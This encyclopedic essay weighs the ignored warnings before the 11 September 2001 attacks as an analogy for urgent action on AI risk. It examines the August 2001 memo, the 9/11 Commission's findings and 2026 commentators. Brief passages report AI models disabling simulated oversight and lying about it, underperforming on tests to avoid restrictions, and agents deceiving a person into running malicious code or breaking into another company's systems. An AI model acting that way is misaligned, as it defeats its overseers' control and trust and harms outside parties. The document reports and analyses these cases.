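# Warnings before past disasters as an argument for urgent action on AI

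## What it means to warn by comparison with a past disaster

A warning analogy is an argument that a present danger deserves action because it resembles one that someone warned about before a past disaster. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people often cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 6 August, five weeks before the attacks, President George W. Bush received a memo titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" in the President's Daily Brief, a classified intelligence summary. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, later wrote of a "failure of imagination", meaning a failure to take seriously a kind of attack that had not happened before. People who want governments to act quickly on AI argue that specialists are again giving warnings while the people in charge are focused on something else.

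In such an argument, the past event is the source case and the present situation is the target case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the general form. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target is concluded to have that feature or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it varies widely. Support is strong when engineers predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through pipes, because the same mathematics governs both. It is weaker in Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they circle the sun and some have moons.

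Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness of relations, which can hold between things that have little or nothing concrete in common. The 2001 comparison therefore depends on whether the parts of each case relate to each other in the same way, not on whether a computer program resembles a hijacked airliner.

### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who uses a warning analogy may be making any of three claims, and often doesn't say which. The most modest is that a warning isn't wrong just because people ignore it. A stronger claim is that the present danger is likely to be real because it resembles one that was. Some people also claim that a particular remedy follows, such as a new agency or a halt to some line of research.

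An invented example shows how easily these can occur separately. An engineer spends years telling a town council that its earth dam has too small a spillway, the channel that lets floodwater past, but the council does nothing. A flood pours over the top, washes the dam away and drowns forty people. Ten years later, a man in the next valley says that the concrete dam above his own town will fail in the next big flood, and demands that his council empty the reservoir. When the councillors laugh at him, he reminds them that the engineer was ignored too.

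He is right that their laughter proves nothing. But his dam has a spillway large enough for several times the worst flood on record, and water running over concrete does far less damage than water running over packed earth. The resemblance gives him little reason to expect a collapse. Nor does his remedy follow: an empty reservoir would leave the town without drinking water, and even the earth dam needed only a wider spillway. The philosopher Mary Hesse introduced a two-column layout for arguments of this sort in 1966, and his looks like this in it:

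| | Earth dam (source case) | Concrete dam (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Stands above a town; the council dismissed a warning | Stands above a town; the council dismissed a warning |
| Known differences | Packed earth, small spillway | Concrete, large spillway |
| Not yet known | The foundations were sound | Nobody has checked the foundations |
| Inference | Collapsed in a flood | Will collapse in a flood? |

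Hesse called the relations across the columns horizontal and those within a column vertical. The vertical ones matter most here. In the left-hand column, the flood and the small spillway caused the dam to fail; the council's indifference only meant that nobody widened the spillway in time. A dismissive council is therefore evidence about whether anyone would repair a fault, but very weak evidence about whether there is one. The 2001 attack likewise happened because al-Qaeda had planned it, and how much attention officials gave the threat affected the chance of stopping it.

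Reminding people of ignored warnings before past disasters can justify investigating a danger, but it takes a good deal more to put a probability on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy makes a similar distinction between two senses of "plausible". A plausible idea may have some degree of probability, or there may just be enough initial grounds to look into it. A defender of the analogy could answer with John Stuart Mill's view that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion. That seems fair, though the increase may be tiny, and the known differences lower the probability.

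Some uses of a source case don't require close resemblance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found their authors using that history to borrow concepts, learn which policies fail, and make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. Differences can also help, since it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. But several of those authors also admit that history supplies only one case, which nobody can rerun with a different response to see what would have happened. This limitation seriously weakens any claim about remedies.

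### Signals, noise and two ways of being wrong

Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, gave the study of warnings its best-known pair of terms, signals and noise. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises her explanation of the surprise at Pearl Harbor in 1941 as the United States having missed the signals amid the noise. Signals are the reports that turn out to matter, though nothing marks them as signals when they arrive. Noise is the mass of other reports that hide them beforehand. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" in his 30 years there, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). He was announcing an AI Threat Assessment Centre, whose job is to sort real dangers from bluster.

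Anyone who does this sorting can make two kinds of error. A miss is a disaster for which nobody took adequate action, and a false alarm is a warning of a disaster that was not coming. With a given quality of information, reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports in a year and 10 of them concern real plots. Its officers recognise 9 of the 10 and wrongly raise the alarm over only 5% of the other 990, or about 50. They have raised the alarm about 59 times, been right 9 times, and missed one plot. An inquiry after the resulting attack would find the overlooked report in the files, but it would be less likely to dwell on the 50 false alarms that made the report hard to pick out.

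Several distortions can affect how people judge past warnings. People who know an outcome tend to judge that it was more foreseeable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias that psychologists have demonstrated in experiments. A selection effect arises when someone counts only some of the cases, here the warnings that disasters later made famous. The prevention paradox has the opposite effect, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm. Warning fatigue is the decline in people's attention after many warnings have passed without harm, and it can follow both real false alarms and prevented disasters.

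People may recognise a warning sign and still do nothing. The warning–response gap is the gap between receiving a warning and acting on it. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints part of the foreword that Schelling, an economist and strategist, wrote for Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor. Schelling counted among the causes of surprise jobs that everyone assumes someone else is doing, procrastination, and decisions delayed by internal disagreement. He added that people cannot rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, by which time it is usually too late. People who hope for a clearer signal about AI often speak of a warning shot, a limited harm or near miss that reveals a larger danger and might prompt action.

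### What people fear from AI, and who gives the warnings

Misuse means people using AI to do great harm. The central fear is that AI will give unskilled people abilities that used to take years of training. McCallum put the most weight on biological weapons, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He said many terrorists since al-Qaeda's time have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but have found them hard to get. AI might give them the knowledge, or might generate pathogens nobody has seen before, though he said neither had happened yet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to judge how much the need for materials still holds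 novices back. The evidence is much firmer for cyberattacks. Criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that nobody can stop. According to Bengio and colleagues, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. The tendency could come from misalignment, a mismatch between what a system does and what its developers intend. In one small experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In laboratory tests with more capable models,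 some that were told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about having done so. Expert views on where this leads range widely, from considering a catastrophe implausible to taking human extinction seriously. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. By July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) described accumulating cases in which AI agents violate their instructions, and a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

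Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, is the most prominent of the researchers giving these warnings. He told the press at the UN report's release that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (United Nations, 2026). He co-chairs the 40-member UN panel and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, so the two assessments are less independent than they may look. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the launch that the world could no longer plead ignorance, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). A commission of inquiry might write something similar after a disaster.

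Company heads also warn about products they sell. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in which he named biology as his greatest worry and wrote of a serious risk of an attack with millions of casualties. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he also listed AI companies themselves among the dangers, and called that awkward for someone in his position. He imagined the report that a competent security official would send to a head of state about AI, which is more or less a President's Daily Brief. Listeners cannot tell from the essay alone whether to discount all this as advertising for a powerful product or give it extra weight as an admission against interest.

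Intelligence agencies are the third group, and the one closest to the warnings of 2001. In October 2025 McCallum called it "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, but said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film, as The Independent (2025) reported. The following June the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the Five Eyes alliance, told business leaders to expect a transformation of cyber risk within months. Although the warning was alarming, the agencies recommended mostly routine measures in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), including faster software updates, tighter limits on access and rehearsals for a breach. They said these measures were not new.

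### Four kinds of warning

A warning can be about an enemy's plan, a flaw in a machine, a natural hazard or a technology that nobody has built yet. The evidence for these kinds of warning differs a great deal.

- An enemy's plan leaves intercepted messages, informants' tips and odd purchases or journeys. The planners hide what they can. They may also call the attack off when they see extra guards, and then nobody can be sure afterwards how close it was.
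- A flaw in a machine leaves worn parts and test results, and engineers who doubt a result can usually repeat the test.
- Natural hazards leave written records and, further back, layers of sand or ash from which geologists estimate how often a wave or an eruption of a given size occurs. Precautions on land do not change when the next earthquake comes.
- A technology that nobody has built yet has no record of failures at all. People who warn about it have to argue from theory, from trends and from experiments on weaker versions.

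The dangers of AI fall under more than one of these kinds. Misuse depends partly on enemies' plans, and MI5 has already caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance. It also depends on what future models will be able to do, which no informant can reveal. Loss of control lies somewhere between a flaw in a machine and a technology not yet built, since researchers can test today's models but the systems they fear most don't exist yet. McCallum said that human history offers no experience of facing an actor smarter than people are, and CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him calling the situation "genuinely novel". If he is right, nobody can estimate the likelihood of losing control from a past disaster, even if the story of an ignored warning fits well.

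Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes them harder to test. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. An intelligence officer faces a similar problem when a suspect may know about the surveillance, though an engineer testing a possibly faulty seal does not.

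## The August 2001 memo and the other warnings before 11 September

The memo of 6 August 2001 was a page-and-a-half warning about the plans of Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Several times that spring and summer, President Bush had asked his briefers whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) decided to write an article on the question. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the memo was the 36th item about bin Laden or al-Qaeda in the President's Daily Brief that year, and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the country. Two of the analysts involved saw it as a chance to tell the president that the danger was current and serious.

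### What the memo contained

The CIA's *Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US* (2001) was mostly about the past. It began by reporting that bin Laden had wanted to attack inside the United States since 1997, and had implied in television interviews that his followers would imitate Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. After American missiles hit his base in Afghanistan in 1998, it said, he told followers that he wanted to retaliate in Washington.

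The memo concluded that bin Laden prepared attacks years in advance and that setbacks did not deter him. His associates had watched the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania as early as 1993, five years before the bombings. Ahmed Ressam, whom a customs officer had caught in December 1999 bringing explosives into the United States from Canada, told the FBI that one of bin Laden's lieutenants had helped with his plan to attack Los Angeles airport. Al-Qaeda members, some of them US citizens, had lived in or visited the country for years.

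The memo mentioned hijacking only near the end. A foreign intelligence service had reported in 1998 that bin Laden wanted to hijack an American aircraft to win the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, an Egyptian cleric in an American prison, but the CIA had been unable to corroborate this. The next sentence, the most alarming in the memo, described "patterns of suspicious activity in this country consistent with preparations for hijackings" or other attacks, including recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. According to the memo, the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden. The FBI and CIA were also investigating a call in May to the American embassy in the United Arab Emirates, from someone who said that bin Laden's supporters were in the United States planning attacks with explosives.

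The memo gave no date or specific target. The only methods it named were explosives and hijacking, and the one hijacking plan it described was the traditional kind, in which hijackers bargain for the release of prisoners. Nothing in it indicated that terrorists might fly airliners into buildings.

The 9/11 Commission later checked every claim in the memo, and its *Notes* give the results. The report of surveillance in New York was based on a man who took four photographs outside a building where he had an immigration appointment and where the FBI also had offices. He said they were for a co-worker in Indiana who had never seen the city. The co-worker, who was in the country illegally on forged papers, fled when he learned that the FBI was asking about him. Agents never discovered his real name, and in June 2003 they closed the case without finding a link to terrorism. The figure of 70 investigations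 was "a generous calculation". The FBI had counted each person in a case separately and had included a dead person, four people already in long-term custody and eight cases closed well before August. Neither the FBI nor the CIA could corroborate the call to the embassy.

The memo's conclusion was right, but none of its recent evidence is known to have come from the plot. Its sound evidence was the older material on bin Laden's stated aims and his record of carrying them out.

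### What officials did with it

Bush told the Commission that the memo was "historical in nature". He said he had known since taking office that al-Qaeda was dangerous, and he remembered being heartened that 70 investigations were under way. The CIA had simply repeated the FBI's number. According to *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, no one checked what was behind it.

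A wider circle of officials received a shorter version the next day. The Senior Executive Intelligence Brief's *Terrorism* (2001) had nearly the same title and opening, but its editors left out the hijackings, the buildings in New York, the call to the embassy and the 70 investigations. The CIA's deputy director later testified that the editors wanted to protect continuing investigations, that the FBI had supplied its information only orally, and that there were no clear rules about what belonged in the brief. The attorney general, the director of the FBI and Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for counterterrorism, were among the people best placed to organise a response at home, and they received this vaguer version instead of the president's. Clarke's group had, however, already discussed the embassy call in May.

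Neither Clarke's group nor any other part of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, met to discuss the memo. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers talked again before 11 September about a possible al-Qaeda attack in the United States. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, visited Bush in Texas on 17 August but did not recall discussing such an attack with him.

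### A summer of alarms, mostly about other countries

By August, officials had been hearing warnings for months. In late May Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that attacks were likely and that "we will wonder what more we could have done to stop them". In June an intelligence report warned of something "very, very, very, very" big. Tenet said that "the system was blinking red". A senior official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the Commission that he and a colleague had considered resigning so they could go public.

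The US government did a great deal abroad in response to the warnings in the summer of 2001, so it is incomplete to say simply that officials ignored them. Commanders put American troops in six countries on the highest level of alert and moved the Fifth Fleet out of its port in Bahrain. The State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. Operations involving 20 countries targeted cells linked to al-Qaeda, and the 9/11 Commission thought these operations might have averted attacks on two or three embassies.

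The government did very little at home. On 2 July the FBI told police forces across the country that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack in the United States, though it could not rule one out. Three days later Clarke met representatives of the domestic agencies, including those responsible for aviation and immigration. Several left believing they could not pass the warning on to their field offices, although a National Security Council staff member remembered asking them to do what they could with it. On 19 July the acting director of the FBI asked his field offices to have teams ready to collect evidence after an attack, but did not ask them to look for plots. The head of the Miami office learned only after 11 September how high the threat level had been.

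Most of the specific reports concerned targets overseas. They came mainly from intercepted communications, which officials trusted more than the human informants who supplied nearly all the information about domestic threats. When a report gave no location, officials assumed the attack would again be abroad. Agencies with foreign duties had experience with such threats and knew how to respond, while the domestic agencies had no plan and nobody told them to make one. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the plot was a foreign threat to domestic targets, which neither the foreign nor the domestic agencies were looking for.

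Even in hindsight, the commissioners could not be certain that the summer's reports were about the 11 September plot. If some were about other operations, part of what now looks like a build-up of warnings about the attacks was unrelated to them.

### Leads inside the country

Three other pieces of information were closer to the plot than anything in the memo, and none of them reached the president.

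On 10 July an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent headquarters what is now called the Phoenix memo. He had noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending civil aviation schools in Arizona, and he raised the possibility that bin Laden was sending students in a coordinated effort. He recommended that the FBI list such schools, build contacts with them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek authority to get visa information on applicants. Nobody acted on the recommendations, and no manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks. The memo was less prescient than its reputation suggests, because the agent was worried mainly about a bomb on an aircraft. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that acting on his recommendations would have uncovered the plot, though doing so might have made the FBI take the next case more seriously.

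That case began in mid-August, when agents in Minneapolis investigated Zacarias Moussaoui. He knew little about flying but had signed up to practise on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa, and the agents asked for a warrant to search his laptop. Headquarters thought the evidence was too thin and complained that the request would get people "spun up". A supervisor in Minneapolis replied that he meant it to, because he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The man at headquarters told him this was not going to happen. Tenet heard about the arrest on 23 August in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He took it to be the FBI's business and told nobody at the White House.

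The last lead concerned two al-Qaeda operatives, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. The CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that he had an American visa. By March it had a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it told neither the FBI nor the State Department, whose watchlist might have stopped them. Mihdhar left the United States, obtained a new visa and flew back to New York on 4 July 2001. In late August an FBI analyst working at the CIA connected this information, and both men were added to the watchlist. An analyst at FBI headquarters then asked the New York office to find Mihdhar, but she marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. She also wrongly believed that agents on criminal cases could not take part. One of those agents replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The office assigned the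 search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

The two men made little effort to hide. They used their real names, and Hazmi had been listed in the San Diego telephone book. On 27 August he used his debit card to buy tickets for himself and his brother on American Airlines Flight 77, which the hijackers flew into the Pentagon.

### The briefs that the CIA released in 2026

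On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the CIA released 71 items from the President's Daily Brief, dated from February 1998 to 12 September 2001. Two of them, including the August memo, were already public, as CBS News' *CIA declassifies dozens of never-before-seen intelligence reports related to 9/11* (2026) reported.

Analysts wrote in a 10 September 1998 brief for President Bill Clinton that al-Qaeda "may fly an explosive-packed airplane into a US city", but added that they had no conclusive information about bin Laden's intentions. The Commission had already described what appears to be the same report, which came from someone who walked into an American consulate in East Asia and which nobody could corroborate. The release shows that the report reached the president's brief, which had never been clearly established, according to Ynet (2026). The 2001 hijackers relied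 on full fuel tanks rather than a cargo of explosives, so the report did not forecast their plot. But it was close enough to justify some work on how terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, and the Counterterrorist Center never did that work.

Analysts often had to pass on reports they distrusted. Hindustan Times' *Pre-9/11 warnings about Osama Bin Laden* (2026) reports that on 3 July 1998 they told Clinton that bin Laden might be planning an operation soon, possibly in the United States, but questioned the reliability of some of their sources. That December they described a possible hijacking in more detail. The Associated Press' *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026) quotes them as writing that conspirators had evaded security checks in a trial run at a New York airport.

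In a brief of 3 August 1999, American officials considered whether al-Qaeda was planting the many reports about different targets to mislead them. In July 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, also wondered whether bin Laden was studying American reactions. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, answered that the reporting was convincing. Tenet was right about the danger, but Wolfowitz's question was reasonable, because an enemy who can set off alarms at will can learn how the defenders respond and wear them out.

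Two of the newly released briefs show what the president was told in the last weeks before the attacks. On 24 July 2001 analysts reported that an attack they had thought imminent had been postponed by its planners, though others might still be coming. Ynet describes this as the second postponement in a row. Three days later Clarke told Rice that the surge of reports had stopped, and urged her to keep readiness high. The 28 August brief covered assassination, kidnapping, rockets and chemical or biological weapons, but did not mention aircraft or an attack on American soil. Yet four days earlier the CIA had sent a cable to London and Paris describing Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker", and on the same day as the brief the FBI sent out its request to find Mihdhar.

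Of the 33 titles from 1998 and 1999 in the CIA's *71 Declassified 9/11 related President's Daily Brief products*, five concern weapons of mass destruction or other unconventional weapons, and one mentions aircraft. The February 2001 titles in Hindustan Times' *What CIA warned about before 9/11 attacks* (2026) also concern unconventional weapons. A president who prepared for the method his analysts wrote about most would have prepared for a chemical or biological attack.

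These counts need some caution because the CIA chose what to release. Only 18 of the items date from Bush's presidency before the attacks, while the Commission counted more than 40 articles related to bin Laden in the same months, so more than half of those remain secret. The agency also has an interest in being seen to have given warning, and in its announcement the CIA (2026) praised its analysts' efforts to do so despite "sparse, vague, and imperfect information". That description of the information still seems accurate. The Associated Press judged that the documents added nothing new about the planning of the attacks, and Jamie Gorelick, a former Commission member, told reporters that they were consistent with the Commission's findings.

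### What the Commission meant by imagination

The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important. But it also listed many people who had thought of a plane being used as a weapon. An accomplice of Ramzi Yousef told the Philippine authorities in 1995 that he and Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered a suicide hijacking in August 1999 and judged it unlikely, because it would give al-Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped the idea as too unrealistic and too distracting.

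Nobody took any of these scenarios further. After Pearl Harbor the intelligence agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks, which the Commission summarised in four steps. Analysts work out how an enemy might strike and list the signs that would give each plan away. Agencies then collect intelligence on those signs, and the government builds defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The commissioners believed that this method would soon have exposed the plotters' main difficulty, finding people who were willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been one of the signs to watch for, and people who read the reports from Phoenix and Minneapolis would have seen why they mattered. The Commission found no evidence that the agencies regularly used the method, except in work on al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

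This is the most useful part of the Commission's account because it replaces a vague complaint with something an agency could do. It may still reflect some hindsight. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, when there were tens or hundreds of thousands of terrorism warnings. Analysts who applied the method to truck bombs, poisons and attacks on ships would have had long lists of signs for those as well. Even Clarke, who was more alarmed than almost anyone, underestimated the scale of the attacks. In a note to Rice on 4 September 2001, he asked her to imagine the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans, and the attacks a week later killed nearly 3,000 people.

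### Was it a warning or a history?

The memo became a matter of public dispute in April 2004, when Rice testified to the Commission. Commission member Richard Ben-Veniste put it to her that the memo had warned of attacks inside the country. She answered that it was historical information based on old reporting and contained no new threat information. Two days later the White House released the text with a fact sheet, reproduced in *White House Releases Text of Declassified Intelligence Briefing* (2004). In the fact sheet, officials argued that the memo told Bush only what was publicly well known, that bin Laden wanted to attack inside the United States. They said that it contained just two recent items, the photographs in New York and the call to the embassy, and that nothing connected either with 11 September.

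The National Security Archive, which collects and publishes declassified documents, was unconvinced. In a note reprinted in Saylor Academy's *Memo Example*, it contrasted the memo's text with what White House officials had said about it over the previous two years.

Rice's description of the memo as historical fits most of it, but not all. On 6 August the photographs and the call were recent, and nobody had yet explained them fully. Even according to the fact sheet, the author found the patterns of activity worrisome, partly because a defendant in the embassy bombings trial had told the FBI that bin Laden would retaliate for any convictions. A New York jury had convicted four men in that trial on 29 May. It is also odd to treat the memo's historical content as a reason for calm, because it showed that bin Laden announced attacks, took years to prepare them and then carried them out.

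The memo gave officials no one to arrest and nowhere to guard, so people who call it an actionable warning are not using "actionable" in its usual sense. Bush could still have responded to a vague warning by asking the FBI what its 70 investigations were, or what else its field offices had noticed. On this view his fault, if he had one, was to be reassured by the number of investigations without asking what they were. That is a real criticism, but it is much milder than the charge that he knew an attack was coming and did nothing.

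### What different action might have achieved

The government had responded very differently to a similar alarm less than two years earlier. In December 1999 police in Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists, and Ressam's arrest followed soon after. Senior officials gave the threat frequent attention, and the FBI shared information that it normally kept to itself. News programmes covered Ressam for a week, and worried people swamped FBI offices with calls. The 9/11 Commission took this as evidence that the government could mobilise. But in 1999 people were already anxious about computer failures at the turn of the millennium, and the news about Ressam let them connect the threat with a specific person, whereas in the summer of 2001 almost everything about the threat was secret.

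The Commission also thought that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have led the FAA to expand its no-fly lists, put armed marshals on domestic flights, strengthen cockpit doors and tell crews to expect a different kind of hijacker. The FAA could also have ordered searches of passengers flagged by the airlines' computer system for identifying possible threats, which flagged 10 of the 19 hijackers on 11 September. Searching them would have helped only if the screeners had taken away their knives, and the FAA could hardly have strengthened every cockpit door in the five weeks after the memo.

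Finding the men already in the country was probably the better chance to stop the plot. The 9/11 Commission believed that the FBI might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi with more resources and a different approach, though it would have needed luck as well as skill. Agents could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses to al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS Cole in October 2000, which alone could have derailed the plan. But the commissioners doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist earlier would have been enough by itself, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to enter the country.

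For the memo to have prevented the attacks, four things would have had to happen in turn. Bush or Rice would have had to call the agencies together, the agencies to press their field offices, and the reports from Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York to reach someone who saw the connection. That person would then have had to persuade others to act within about five weeks. If we assume, for illustration, that each step had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in eight. Having more than one lead to find improves the odds somewhat.

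The 9/11 Commission thought that a public appeal for Mihdhar and Hazmi could have delayed or disrupted the plot even if nobody had found them. Ramzi Binalshibh, who helped to organise the attacks, said under interrogation in 2003 that their planner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, would have cancelled them if he had known that Moussaoui had been arrested. A captive's account of what someone else would have done is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the risks that publicity would have posed to the hijackers. The FBI would have considered a public appeal only if it had believed an attack was imminent, and in late August 2001 nobody there believed that Mihdhar and Hazmi were about to carry one out.

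## How the 2001 warnings are used to argue for action on AI, and how far the comparison holds

The 25th anniversary of the attacks, in September 2026, prompted several current and former American officials to compare 2001 with the present state of AI. Most draw on the wider record of that summer rather than the memo of 6 August. They cite the Phoenix memo, the two al-Qaeda operatives the FBI failed to find, George Tenet's remark that the system was "blinking red", and above all the 9/11 Commission's phrase "failure of imagination".

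Two people who do name the memo are sceptical about how much it proves. In Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026), a journalist recalls a 9/11 Commission member asking Condoleezza Rice for the memo's title, but argues that the damning evidence was the CIA's and FBI's missed chances to find Mihdhar and Hazmi, rather than the memo. In *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* (2026), his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Bruce Hoffman cited the memo but questioned whether the attacks were fundamentally an intelligence failure. He counted it as the thirty-sixth such warning, though it was the first that year about an attack inside the United States.

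### Four arguments from 2001

Jen Easterly worked in counterterrorism before leading the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks, from 2021 to 2025. Her August 2026 essay in The New York Times, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), compares warnings from 2001 with two AI incidents from the summer of 2026. The warnings were the Phoenix memo, intelligence that two known operatives had entered the United States, and a stream of classified reports about an imminent plot. In one AI incident, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and used invented identities to deceive a person into running it. In the other, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents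 were responsible. Easterly thinks these incidents are easy to dismiss because neither did serious harm.

Easterly proposes a weekly AI risks council, where technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of foreign models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for these signals was, and what the government should do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment, with the evidence for and against each scenario. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that none of this needs a new agency or law. She points to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which her agency built and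 where rival companies shared information about threats.

Her remedy fits the events of 2001 well. That August, no single person with the power to act received all the reports from Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York, and her plan provides such a person. She is less convincing about the law. The FBI could not have refused a presidential order to share its files, but a private company could probably refuse government testers access to an unreleased model.

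Philip Bobbitt, who was senior director for strategic planning at the National Security Council under President Clinton, published his comparison in the same newspaper on 10 September. Sean Lawson's *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), a hostile reply to several of these writers, quotes its main passages. Bobbitt's evidence from the past is his own prediction of the attacks, which he says he made in a memo to Clinton's national security adviser in the summer of 1999. He now expects "another set of predictable attacks": an AI-designed cyberattack on infrastructure such as the financial and health care systems, and a biological attack by a small group, or even a lone nihilist, who uses AI to design a deadly and contagious pathogen. He complains that the country is not taking steps to prevent such attacks or "preclude the effects", so he evidently wants it to limit the damage as well as stop the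 attackers.

Bobbitt's correct forecast in 1999 is a small reason to listen to him. Several other people in government had imagined something like the attacks by then, and a fair test of his forecasting would also count any predictions that failed. The Czech news site Lidovky.cz (2026) repeats his two dangers and adds Schelling's remark that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Schelling was right, but an unfamiliar danger may still be improbable.

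Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, based his comparison more on institutions than on attacks. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) quotes his testimony of 21 July that the government before 2001 could not take seriously a threat outside its existing categories, or connect information that different institutions held. He called AI "in its own way, a similar kind of challenge", because it is advancing faster than institutions adapt and private companies hold the most important information. According to the news agency IANS (2026), he added that people had already used AI for automated espionage, ransomware and attacks on critical targets.

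The remedy he urged at the hearing was much stricter enforcement of the controls on selling advanced chips to China, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). This has little to do with his diagnosis. If the government can't see inside American AI companies, keeping chips from Chinese ones won't help it do so. A defender could answer that a longer lead over China gives American institutions more time to adapt. That seems reasonable, but it is an argument about competition with China and doesn't depend on the comparison with 2001.

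The House Intelligence Committee approved its review on 31 August at the memorial in Pennsylvania where one of the four hijacked aircraft crashed. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said in a statement that the next strategic attack might involve AI or biological threats instead of hijacked airliners (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Recommendation 11 of 20 concerns what the members called "Black Swan" risks from AI. The term means rare and extreme events that nobody foresaw, but many people have warned about this danger. The members cite the 9/11 Commission's concern about terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction. They say that the most advanced language models might make it significantly easier for terrorists to carry out more destructive attacks, and that developers' safeguards cannot fully prevent this.

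Recommendation 11 is entirely about misuse. It does not mention loss of control, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The members also proposed very little to prevent misuse. They wrote that no single approach existed, that agencies and policymakers "must carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from terrorists, and that the intelligence agencies should adopt advanced AI faster themselves. Gizmodo mocked this, with some justification.

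Faster adoption of AI might help analysts search their own files. The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) says confidently that AI would have "joined the dots" before the 2001 attacks. But an FBI analyst had already made the connection about Mihdhar by late August 2001, and the request to find him still went out marked "Routine".

### One anniversary, many warnings

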